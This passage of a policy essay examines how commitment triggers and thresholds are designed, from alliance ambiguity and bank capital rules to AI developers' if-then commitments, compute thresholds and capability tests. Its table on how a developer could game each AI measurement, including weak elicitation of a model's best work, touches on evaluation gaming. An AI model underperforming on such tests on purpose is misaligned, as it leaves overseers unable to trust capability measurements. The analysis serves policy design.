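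Such a range may not exist. If the ally stood to gain 60 instead of 20, it would provoke a war whenever the chance of help was above a third, and no probability would restrain both sides. The two sides also have to make similar guesses about the chance of help. If the adversary thinks it is 30% and the ally thinks it is 70%, each has a reason to start a war.

Benson's result depends on the assumption that a promise changes the ally's behaviour. Schelling and Fearon left this out, so in their accounts anything short of full commitment looks like reluctance to fight. Ambiguity is less useful if the protector can easily see who started a war, because it can then promise to help the ally only if the ally is attacked. But Benson (2012) argues in *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design* that this conditional promise distorts the settlement the two sides can expect from bargaining more than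 a probabilistic promise does.

Emboldening an ally can deter aggression. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay find that an aggressor may leave a country alone because outside support has made that country readier to fight back. The effect of emboldening an ally therefore depends largely on whether it would use its confidence to resist demands or to make them.

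### Hiding whether one can respond

A state can also be vague about whether it has the weapons to respond. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big country deciding whether to attack a small one that may have advanced weapons. The big country's leader may be a hawk who would attack in any case, a dove who never would, or an opportunist who would attack a country known to be unarmed but is normally deterred by an armed one.

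Suppose the small country puts the chance of facing a hawk at 10% and an opportunist at 50%. An attack would do it 100 units of damage, or 80 if it had the weapons, and a weapons programme would be sure to succeed. If inspectors reveal everything, the country has a 60% chance of being attacked if unarmed and 10% if armed. Arming cuts its expected loss from 60 to 8, so the weapons are worth 52. If nobody can see the weapons, getting them reduces the damage from an attack but not the chance of one, so they are worth at most 60% of 20, or 12. The country will therefore buy weapons costing between 12 and 52 under inspection but not under secrecy.

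This surprising result, that inspections can encourage a country to arm, needs several assumptions:

- The big country cannot bind itself to leave an unarmed country alone.
- It fears that the small country's leader might share weapons with terrorists. Without this fear, a country that had weapons would simply show them, and everyone would conclude that a country showing none had none.
- Weapons are cheap enough that the small country would buy them under inspection. If they were too expensive even then, ambiguity would gain the big country nothing.

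Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to mistakenly attack a country that turns out to be armed. Others may wrongly believe that an unarmed country has weapons. Saddam Hussein refused to dispel doubts about whether Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction because he thought admitting it had none would invite an attack. Those doubts became the main public argument for the American invasion of 2003.

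### Taiwan

The United States ended its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979. The Act, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, treats any attempt to determine Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, "including by boycotts or embargoes", as a threat to the region and "of grave concern to the United States". Under the Act, American policy is to supply defensive arms and to keep the capacity to resist force against the island. If a threat arises, the only automatic step is that the president must promptly inform Congress, after which the president and Congress decide together on "appropriate action".

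American governments have usually declined to say whether they would fight for Taiwan. This "strategic ambiguity" was meant to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence.

Two Brookings policy briefs from March 2026 argue that the United States should end its ambiguity about whether it would defend Taiwan, but they recommend opposite policies. *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* says the United States should signal openly that it would defend the island against aggression. It argues that ambiguity was safe in the early 1980s because China could not have mounted a serious invasion. Now that China has a much stronger military, its doubts about American will could tempt it to attack. *A strategy for staying out* starts from the same military change but concludes that the United States should announce that it will not fight. It argues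 that a war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and might turn nuclear, and that Taiwan's autonomy is not vital to American security. It recommends moving American forces back before making any formal announcement, so the United States might conceal the policy at first.

The disagreement is mainly about how much Taiwan matters to the United States, which no theory of commitment can settle. The theory is useful for addressing the fear that a clear promise would embolden Taipei. The United States could promise to help only if Taiwan had not formally declared independence. That condition would be easy to verify because a declaration would be public, unlike the origins of a skirmish off Quemoy. A clear promise against invasion would still leave the United States to deal with blockades and other pressure. Even according to the brief in favour of clarity, successful deterrence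 would probably push China towards indirect coercion.

President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan. When President Trump was asked whether it would, after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he said that Xi had asked him too and that he had replied, "I don't talk about that." This was close to the traditional policy, but he also accused Taiwan's leaders of "going independent because they want to get into a war". Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) explains that the accusation was unsettling because American help implicitly depends on Taiwan not being at fault, and Trump seemed ready to find that it was.

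The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is established American wording, but Beijing would prefer the United States to say that it opposes independence. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported that a $14 billion arms package, which Trump had called a "negotiating chip", still needed his approval.

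Officially, the ambiguity remains. Brookings' *A view from Taiwan on Trump's China visit* says it is intact and still restrains both sides, while Lowy Institute's *In face of Chinese certainty, America offers confusion* denies that Trump's conduct in Beijing was calculated ambiguity. The arms delay gives the critics a good argument, because it could make Beijing think the United States is less likely to fight. Nobody outside China's leadership knows how likely Xi considers it. Taiwanese opinion has barely moved. In polls over the past five years, about half the public has expected the United States to send troops, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

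### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line and change his calculus. He did not specify what amount would count or how the United States would respond, though people remembered the statement as a firm threat. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, killing 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels more support but did not attack.

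On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, while other estimates were in the hundreds. Obama prepared missile strikes. On 29 August Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. Congress looked likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

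The threat probably removed more chemical weapons than the strikes would have, since bombing the stores risked spreading their contents. But Syria had not declared its whole stockpile. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people in April 2017, and Trump responded within three days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase.

Critics say that Obama's retreat damaged American credibility elsewhere and encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later. But Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, before any red line in Syria, and it moved on Crimea just after Ukraine's pro-Russian president fell from power. Research on reputation is divided. *Calculating Credibility* (2005), by Daryl Press, studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War and found that leaders judged threats by the other side's power and interests rather than by whether it had kept its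 word before. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, used data on many more disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. That general tendency can't show that the retreat over Syria caused any particular challenge, so the damage elsewhere is possible but unproven.

Obama ran into difficulty because he had made the condition famous before settling what the response would be or who had to approve it. He suffered much of the political damage that a clear line can bring without getting its main benefit, which is that the other side knows what will happen.

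### NATO and cyber attacks

NATO's leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that several attacks might together amount to an armed attack. The same position appears in the alliance's 2022 strategy, which refers to a "single or cumulative set" of malicious cyber activities. None of these texts gives a figure for damage or deaths. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, said in 2018 that the level of attack that would provoke a response must remain "purposefully vague", and that the response would too.

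Hostile states constantly probe allied networks, so if the threshold were, say, $1 billion of damage, they would know how far they could go. Counting attacks cumulatively helps defend against salami tactics, in which each attack stays below the threshold. Damage alone would also be a poor measure. In June 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of harm. A rule based on damage could have treated this spillover as an attack on NATO months before Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia.

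When the line is left vague, allies don't know where it is either. After hackers working for Iran shut down Albanian government services in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. Other attackers could reasonably conclude that an attack of that size is below the alliance's threshold.

### When each choice fits

A clear line suits an act that is easy to recognise, such as a nuclear test, if the government is willing to respond every time and smaller acts do little harm. Vagueness is better when harm can come in any size, or when an ally might provoke a war and it would be hard to tell who started it. Vagueness works only if others can see that the government has the means to respond. A government can also combine the two by stating a minimum response and leaving the rest open. For example, it might announce that a blockade would bring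 certain sanctions at once, without saying whether it would also send ships.

Drafters who want a response to start without a decision need a precise condition, because "a serious cyber attack" can't trigger anything until somebody decides what counts as serious. They can still keep the condition secret. The American tax authority, for example, scores tax returns with an unpublished formula to help choose which to audit, so taxpayers know that audits happen but not exactly what prompts them.

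An adversary may work out a secret threshold from experience or steal it. Secrecy is harder to keep in an alliance, because every member would want to know what it had agreed to, and a threshold known to 32 governments would probably soon leak.

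## When the threat differs from the one foreseen

Drafters choose a threshold with particular dangers in mind. If a real danger takes a different form, the commitment can go wrong in three ways. The danger may never meet the condition, so no response follows. It may meet the condition but need a different response. Or the response may suit the danger but also meet the conditions of other governments' commitments and set off their responses too.

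### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 killed at least 11,300 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and donors were slow to send money. In 2017 the World Bank arranged $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries, mostly by selling bonds. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money to the affected countries if an outbreak met set conditions. According to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020), the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told an audience in 2017 that when Ebola struck again, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash".

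The bonds' terms were much stricter than that. For Ebola, they required at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in each of two countries. An outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 and became the second worst on record. A year later, Strohecker reported for Reuters that the bonds had paid nothing, although the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency. By the time GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, the death toll had reached 2,169, but only four people had died outside Congo, after a family crossed into Uganda.

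*Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) argues that the bonds worked as designed. The Bank had chosen to insure against epidemics in several countries, so it says critics should have objected to that choice and not to the details of the trigger. That is fair, but it doesn't excuse the design. The designers had West Africa in mind, where Ebola had spread through three countries, yet an outbreak that kills 2,000 people in one poor country needs money at least as urgently as one that kills 250 in two.

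The Bank's best reply was that it had a second fund, the "cash window", for outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' terms. The window paid $50 million towards this outbreak in 2019, after $11.4 million for a smaller one in 2018, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist who had coordinated its work on pandemic influenza, called the scheme "a lot of hype" in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, argued that stronger public-health and veterinary systems would do more to reduce the threat, and cited Bank estimates that investment in them returns 25–88% a year.

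COVID-19 did meet the bonds' terms. For a coronavirus, these included:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in developing countries;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- exponential growth in cases in developing countries, as calculated by an independent company.

The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but the 12-week wait alone ruled out a payment before late March. The company then needed two weeks of data to confirm the growth, and on 17 April it reported that the outbreak had met every condition. Ten days later the Bank divided $195.84 million, the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus, among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

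Critics said the payout was too small and came too late. The World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) presented the money as early help, because the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the insurance paid out. This is weak evidence, since countries that do little testing report few cases. Euromoney's *Coronavirus* warned that poor testing could also have prevented a payout, because the growth condition used only developing countries' figures. The Bank has a stronger defence of the amount, since poor countries received more than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums, and no existing fund could have paid for a pandemic of that size.

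Madhav and colleagues think the terms became so complicated because poor countries and investors wanted different things. The countries wanted money early, when a small amount can stop an outbreak, whereas investors wanted proof that the outbreak was serious and still growing. By the time that proof exists, it may be too late to contain the disease. A trigger that relies on private investors' money will therefore tend to release it late, unless donors pay higher premiums for looser terms.

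### A rule that measured the wrong thing

A trigger can also miss a danger that is plainly within its purpose. Between 1980 and 1990, 1,315 American banks closed or needed federal help, according to GAO, and regulators had often let failing banks stay open while their losses grew. In 1991 Congress passed a law that requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank loses capital (roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes).

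| Category | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | The bank may not pay dividends that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Undercapitalised | The bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | The regulator must take at least one of several steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
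| Critically undercapitalised | The regulator must appoint a receiver to take over the bank within 90 days, or explain in writing why another step would be better |

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, was in the top category when it failed in March 2023. Its parent company's main capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

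SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. The rules let banks ignore such losses on bonds they intended to keep until repayment, so SVB's measured capital hardly changed. But it would have to recognise the losses if withdrawals forced it to sell the bonds. This was a serious risk because 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, and those customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

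On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). They asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank. The deposit insurance fund lost an estimated $16 billion.

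Counting losses on the bonds SVB planned to keep would have shown the problem months earlier. At the end of 2022, SVB had $15.5 billion of capital and $15.2 billion of these losses. Subtracting the losses leaves $0.3 billion, or less than 0.2% of its assets, while the critical category begins at 2%. Even after tax relief on the losses, SVB would have been in or near that category. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that SVB had also used an option to exclude losses on bonds that it might sell. Ending only that option would have achieved much less, because those losses came to just $2.5 billion.

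The law was also designed for a slow decline. Its deadlines of 45 and 90 days suit a bank whose loans are gradually going bad, but a run brought down SVB in two days. Once the run began, no capital rule could have helped, so a better trigger would have had to require action during 2022.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War illustrates the other two kinds of mismatch. European armies had detailed plans for *mobilisation*, calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. Each general staff feared that an enemy who finished first would attack while its own men were still on trains, so one country's mobilisation became a reason for the next to start. France and Russia had written this into their military convention of 1892, which committed both to mobilise at once, "without previous agreement", if any member of the opposing alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and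 Italy mobilised.

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary decided to attack Serbia, and Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary.

| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Russia prepares to mobilise against Austria-Hungary |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation | Germany sends ultimatums to Russia and France |
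| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia | The German plan sends most of the army west |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium | Britain, a guarantor of Belgian neutrality, declares war |

Germany's response clearly did not fit the event. The crisis was in the east, but Germany's only current plan was to defeat France first, by marching through Belgium, and then turn on Russia. In 1913, staff officers had stopped updating their plan for a mainly eastern war. On 1 August a telegram from London seemed to offer British neutrality if Germany left France alone. The Kaiser wanted to send the army east, but the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and seven of Germany's eight armies went west.

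Russia also had few options. The tsar wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, so as not to threaten Germany. His generals replied that they had no proper plan for this, and that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the railways if they later needed a general one. Russia could have kept a mobilised army inside its borders for weeks, but Germany could not wait, because its plan relied on beating France before Russia was ready and on seizing the Belgian city of Liège in the first few days. The German chancellor apparently learned of the plan to seize Liège only on 31 July.

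In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that these plans took the decision away from the politicians. Other historians think the leaders chose war, or at least knowingly risked it. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer stressed that Germany's leaders had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and saw advantages in fighting Russia before it grew stronger. Moltke had said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". In 1990 the American historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that politicians on both sides understood that Russian general mobilisation would probably mean war, and were not rushed into the decision by their generals.

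The record mostly supports Fischer and Trachtenberg on why war came. The most dangerous decisions were Austria-Hungary's to attack Serbia and Germany's to support it, and both came before any great power had mobilised. Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary did not require Germany to support an attack on Serbia. Leaders also ignored commitments, or delayed acting on them, when they wanted to. Read literally, the Franco-Russian convention required France to mobilise when Austria-Hungary began a partial mobilisation on 25 July, but France waited until 1 August. The tsar cancelled a general mobilisation on 29 July before ordering it again the next day. Italy decided that its alliance did not cover a war its partners had started, and stayed neutral.

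Taylor's argument is stronger as an explanation of what kind of war it was. The plans help explain why a quarrel over Serbia led to an invasion of Belgium within a week, and why leaders who hesitated at the last moment had so few smaller steps to choose from. A government can keep such steps available by preparing several responses and rehearsing the limited ones, though this takes staff and money that generals may prefer to use for the main plan.

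Governments should also check whether their response would meet someone else's condition. The return of UN sanctions in 2025, for example, led Iran to suspend an inspections agreement. The earlier formula for when to respond, p > F/(F + B), can include this risk. Suppose that responding would do an average of L in extra harm by setting off other commitments, whether or not the original danger was real. The cost of a false response rises by L and the benefit of a correct one falls by L, so the government should respond only if

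p > (F + L)/(F + B).

With the earlier figures of $5 billion for F and $30 billion for B, the danger had to be at least 14% likely. A 12% chance of starting a conflict that costs $100 billion makes L $12 billion, which raises the required probability to 49%.

### Adding a general standard

Drafters can add a general standard that lets somebody respond to dangers that don't meet the precise condition. The World Bank's cash window worked like this, and Madhav and colleagues consider it an effective way to keep some flexibility. Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, went further in 2024 with a $500 million fund. A committee decides when to use it, based partly on WHO emergency declarations. The committee could use the fund for a disease that nobody had listed, but Madhav and colleagues warn that countries can't easily predict which outbreaks will qualify. Linking money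 to a declaration may also influence whether officials declare an emergency.

The American bank law had a general standard too. A regulator that found a bank "unsafe or unsound" could, but did not have to, treat it as if it were in a lower category. A well-capitalised bank could drop only to "adequately capitalised", which brought few restrictions. Another section of the law covered poor management and other problems besides capital. The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal regulator, told GAO that it had not used that section to step up pressure on banks.

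A general standard is of little use if the people who apply it can keep putting off a decision. SVB's examiners had seen many of the bank's problems. It had 17 unresolved supervisory concerns at the end of 2019, some about its ability to pay depositors and its management of risk. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

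GAO has recommended since 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as exposure to interest rates or heavy reliance on one type of customer. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agreed that such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind recent failures, but pointed out that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. The Federal Reserve feared that specific criteria would leave examiners too little room to deal with new risks.

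These objections are weaker against a trigger based on how long a warning has gone unanswered. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider stronger action whenever a bank had left a serious concern uncorrected through a full examination cycle. If this instruction had applied to Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, examiners would have had to consider stronger action as early as 2019, but the FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the bank closed. Such a trigger works for any problem an examiner notices, even one the drafters never imagined. But an examiner who wants to avoid confrontation could record fewer concerns or accept a poor correction.

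### Escape clauses that carry a cost

While general standards add responses that a rule leaves out, an *escape clause* lets a party suspend a response or obligation without leaving the agreement. The European Union used one in March 2020. During the pandemic, nearly every member exceeded the 3% deficit limit because lockdowns had cut tax revenue and governments were supporting workers and businesses. This met the condition, but cutting spending to get back under the limit would have deepened the recession. A clause added in 2011 allowed governments to depart from the normal limits in a severe downturn across the EU. On 20 March, the Commission proposed using it, and finance ministers agreed three days later.

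*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) extends to trade agreements the earlier argument that using an override should carry a penalty, but not too severe a one. In the paper's model, two countries first agree on the penalty for using the override. They then set their trade barriers each year, without knowing how strongly their industries will demand protection in future. A country that uses the override accepts the penalty, protects the industry for a time, and then returns to the agreement. Its partner doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the override itself one day.

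A simplified example with invented figures shows why the penalty's size matters. Protecting an industry is worth $1 billion to a government in an ordinary year and $8 billion in a crisis. If the government broke the agreement, it would lose future trade worth $6 billion.

| Penalty for using the clause | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
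| $5 billion | Keeps its obligations | Uses the clause, then returns |
| $10 billion | Keeps its obligations | Breaks the agreement |

In a crisis, breaking the agreement would gain the government $2 billion overall. Using the clause would gain it $3 billion after paying a $5 billion penalty, so it uses the clause and the agreement survives. Any penalty between $1 billion and $6 billion has the same result.

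Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach, because governments know that the terms won't bind them in every future crisis. Trade practice fits their claim that governments use an exit more often when the penalty for using it is smaller. Under world trade rules, a country that invokes the main escape clause may have to compensate its partners or face retaliation. It can usually avoid this by accusing foreign companies of selling below a fair price and imposing "anti-dumping" duties. Governments have opened more than ten times as many anti-dumping cases as cases under the main clause.

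The theory has two limits in emergencies. Drafters need some idea of how large a crisis might be to set the penalty, and they are likely to get that wrong. An escape clause can also only stop a harmful response, so it would not have helped with Congo or SVB, where the response was missing.

The EU's clause carried no penalty, and it far outlasted the emergency that had justified it. The EU economy had recovered to its pre-pandemic size by the end of 2021, but the EU kept the clause in force until the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine as a new reason. In July 2025 it allowed 15 countries to use a separate escape clause for defence spending. Each reason was serious, but a government that expects another exception within a few years has less incentive to reduce its deficit while the economy is growing.

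A financial penalty would have been hard to defend during a pandemic. The EU could instead have ended the clause after a year unless a qualified majority voted to renew it, and required each government that used it to publish a plan for returning to the limit. Governments would then have had to justify each extension. Writing such terms in advance is better than adding exceptions under pressure, as Congress did with its waivers for India and Pakistan in 1998.

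### Expiry, review and updating

An expiry date forces governments to decide again whether a rule still suits the threat. Rosendorff and Milner consider expiry dates and planned renegotiation more burdensome than escape clauses, because they reopen the whole bargain. A rule can also expire at a bad time. The World Bank's pandemic bonds matured on 15 July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic and six weeks after Congo had declared another Ebola outbreak, and the bank did not renew them. Keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaces it is safer, but it gives anyone who prefers the old rule a reason to stall.

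Putting the expiry date on the exception is often more useful, as with the short waivers suggested earlier for the coup clause. Under the 1991 bank law, a regulator may decide not to put a critically undercapitalised bank into receivership, but that decision lapses after 90 days. The regulator must then either appoint a receiver or make a new written decision with the FDIC's agreement.

Reviews can reveal a mismatch before it does harm, but most come after a failure. The bank law, for instance, requires an inspector general to investigate whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now normally $50 million. Such reviews are valuable, but they encourage drafters to prepare for a repeat of the last event. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing a trigger against many simulated outbreaks as well as past ones. Testing the Ebola terms on a large outbreak confined to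 one country would have shown that they paid nothing, and the designers could then have changed them or explained the gap to the public.

A review also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Regulators set up a working group after GAO's 2011 recommendation but decided not to ask Congress for new triggers. GAO repeated its advice after the 2023 bank failures and records that Congress had still not acted by February 2026. That August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures for stepping up action against banks.

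A technical body with the power to change thresholds can update them without waiting for a legislature. This matters most where thresholds go out of date quickly, as limits on AI training compute do. But that power alone may not be enough. The 1991 law let bank regulators add measures of capital by regulation, so they could have counted losses like SVB's without a new act of Congress. They did not, and banks would have opposed the change. If the law had required regulators to publish a decision every year on whether to keep or change each threshold, with reasons, they would at least have had to address the question while interest rates were rising.

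The same power can weaken a rule. In 2018 Congress raised the level of assets at which banks automatically faced stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve then eased the standards for many of them. Drafters can guard against this by letting the updating body tighten a threshold immediately but making it wait a year to loosen one, so that legislators have time to object. The wait would also make it slower to fix a threshold that causes too many false triggers, so the body would need the power to suspend the response for a few weeks at a time, provided it published its reasons.

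## Choosing a measurement that can trigger action on AI

AI developers have been making if-then commitments, which are automatic triggers for their own models, since 2023. The condition in these commitments is a model's capability, which is harder to observe than an invasion or a nuclear test because it has to be inferred from a measurement. Developers do not agree on which measurement to use.

### What companies promised

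Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and committed the company to pause training if it could not put a level's required protections in place in time. OpenAI published a similar framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

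Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help. People can agree on this commitment even if they disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty.

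These commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to build such weapons, so the company switched on its stronger protections without waiting for proof. This is similar to a law that treats its condition as met by default.

Companies have also loosened their commitments. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with the stronger protections to exclude some insider threats. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

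The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever it lacked adequate protections. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its models had approached some thresholds without clear evidence that showed whether they had crossed them, and that governments had been slow to act.

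Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had seen a draft. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, because a pause that only lets a less careful company take the lead may do no good. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. This looks like the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, in which the plan that seemed best when it was made no longer seems best when it is time to carry it out. Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself, and the only penalty was damage to its reputation.

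### The conditions of 2020

Some sceptics doubt that any condition would lead to a pause. In 2020, a list of achievements that ought to make developers stop might have included passing a Turing test, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and speeding up AI research. In a controlled Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that July. By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. No developer paused for any of these, and the sceptics expect people to explain away the next set of conditions too.

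However, nobody had promised to stop in those cases, so they are weak evidence of whether developers would keep such a promise. They are better evidence that people choose conditions badly when they write them years ahead. Passing the Turing test and winning the medal would also have been false triggers, because neither skill is very dangerous in itself. Faster AI research is harder to dismiss as a trigger, since it could leave less time to deal with every other danger.

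### Four measurements

A useful measurement gives a warning early enough to act on, rises with the danger and is hard to manipulate. None of the four main candidates does well on all three.

| Measurement | How early it warns | How well it tracks danger | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Poorly, and less well as methods improve | Split the work between several models or leave some of it out of the count |
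| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Well for specific skills, less well for judgment | Choose easy tests or make little effort to get the model's best work |
| AI's share of AI research | After the speed-up has begun | Closely, but for one danger only | Redefine "research" or AI's part in it |
| Log-perplexity | During training | Fairly well for general ability, but it misses later training | Spoil the score on the test text |

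### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For the main stage of training a language model, it is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training, so a compute threshold can apply before a dangerous model exists.

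The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds were meant to pick out the most capable models, but they have become less reliable as training has become more efficient. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, that count includes later training as well as the main stage. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

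Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a rule based only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some powerful models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

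A lower threshold would help only for a while. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a fifth each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25 in about 17 months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover more and more harmless models. International agreements that monitor only large computing centres could also miss dangerous models, since smaller centres may soon be enough to train them.

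Compute is therefore a better trigger for inspections than for stopping work. An unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a missed danger, so by the earlier formula, p > F/(F + B), even a weak signal can justify an inspection.

### Capability tests

Most if-then commitments concern what a model can do, and capability tests measure this most directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Unlike a compute figure, this result can justify a specific response, such as blocking certain requests.

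It is hard to make tests that keep up with the models. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, usually 50%. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer, and paying skilled people to complete them for comparison becomes expensive. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

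The update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR had estimated how long people would take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

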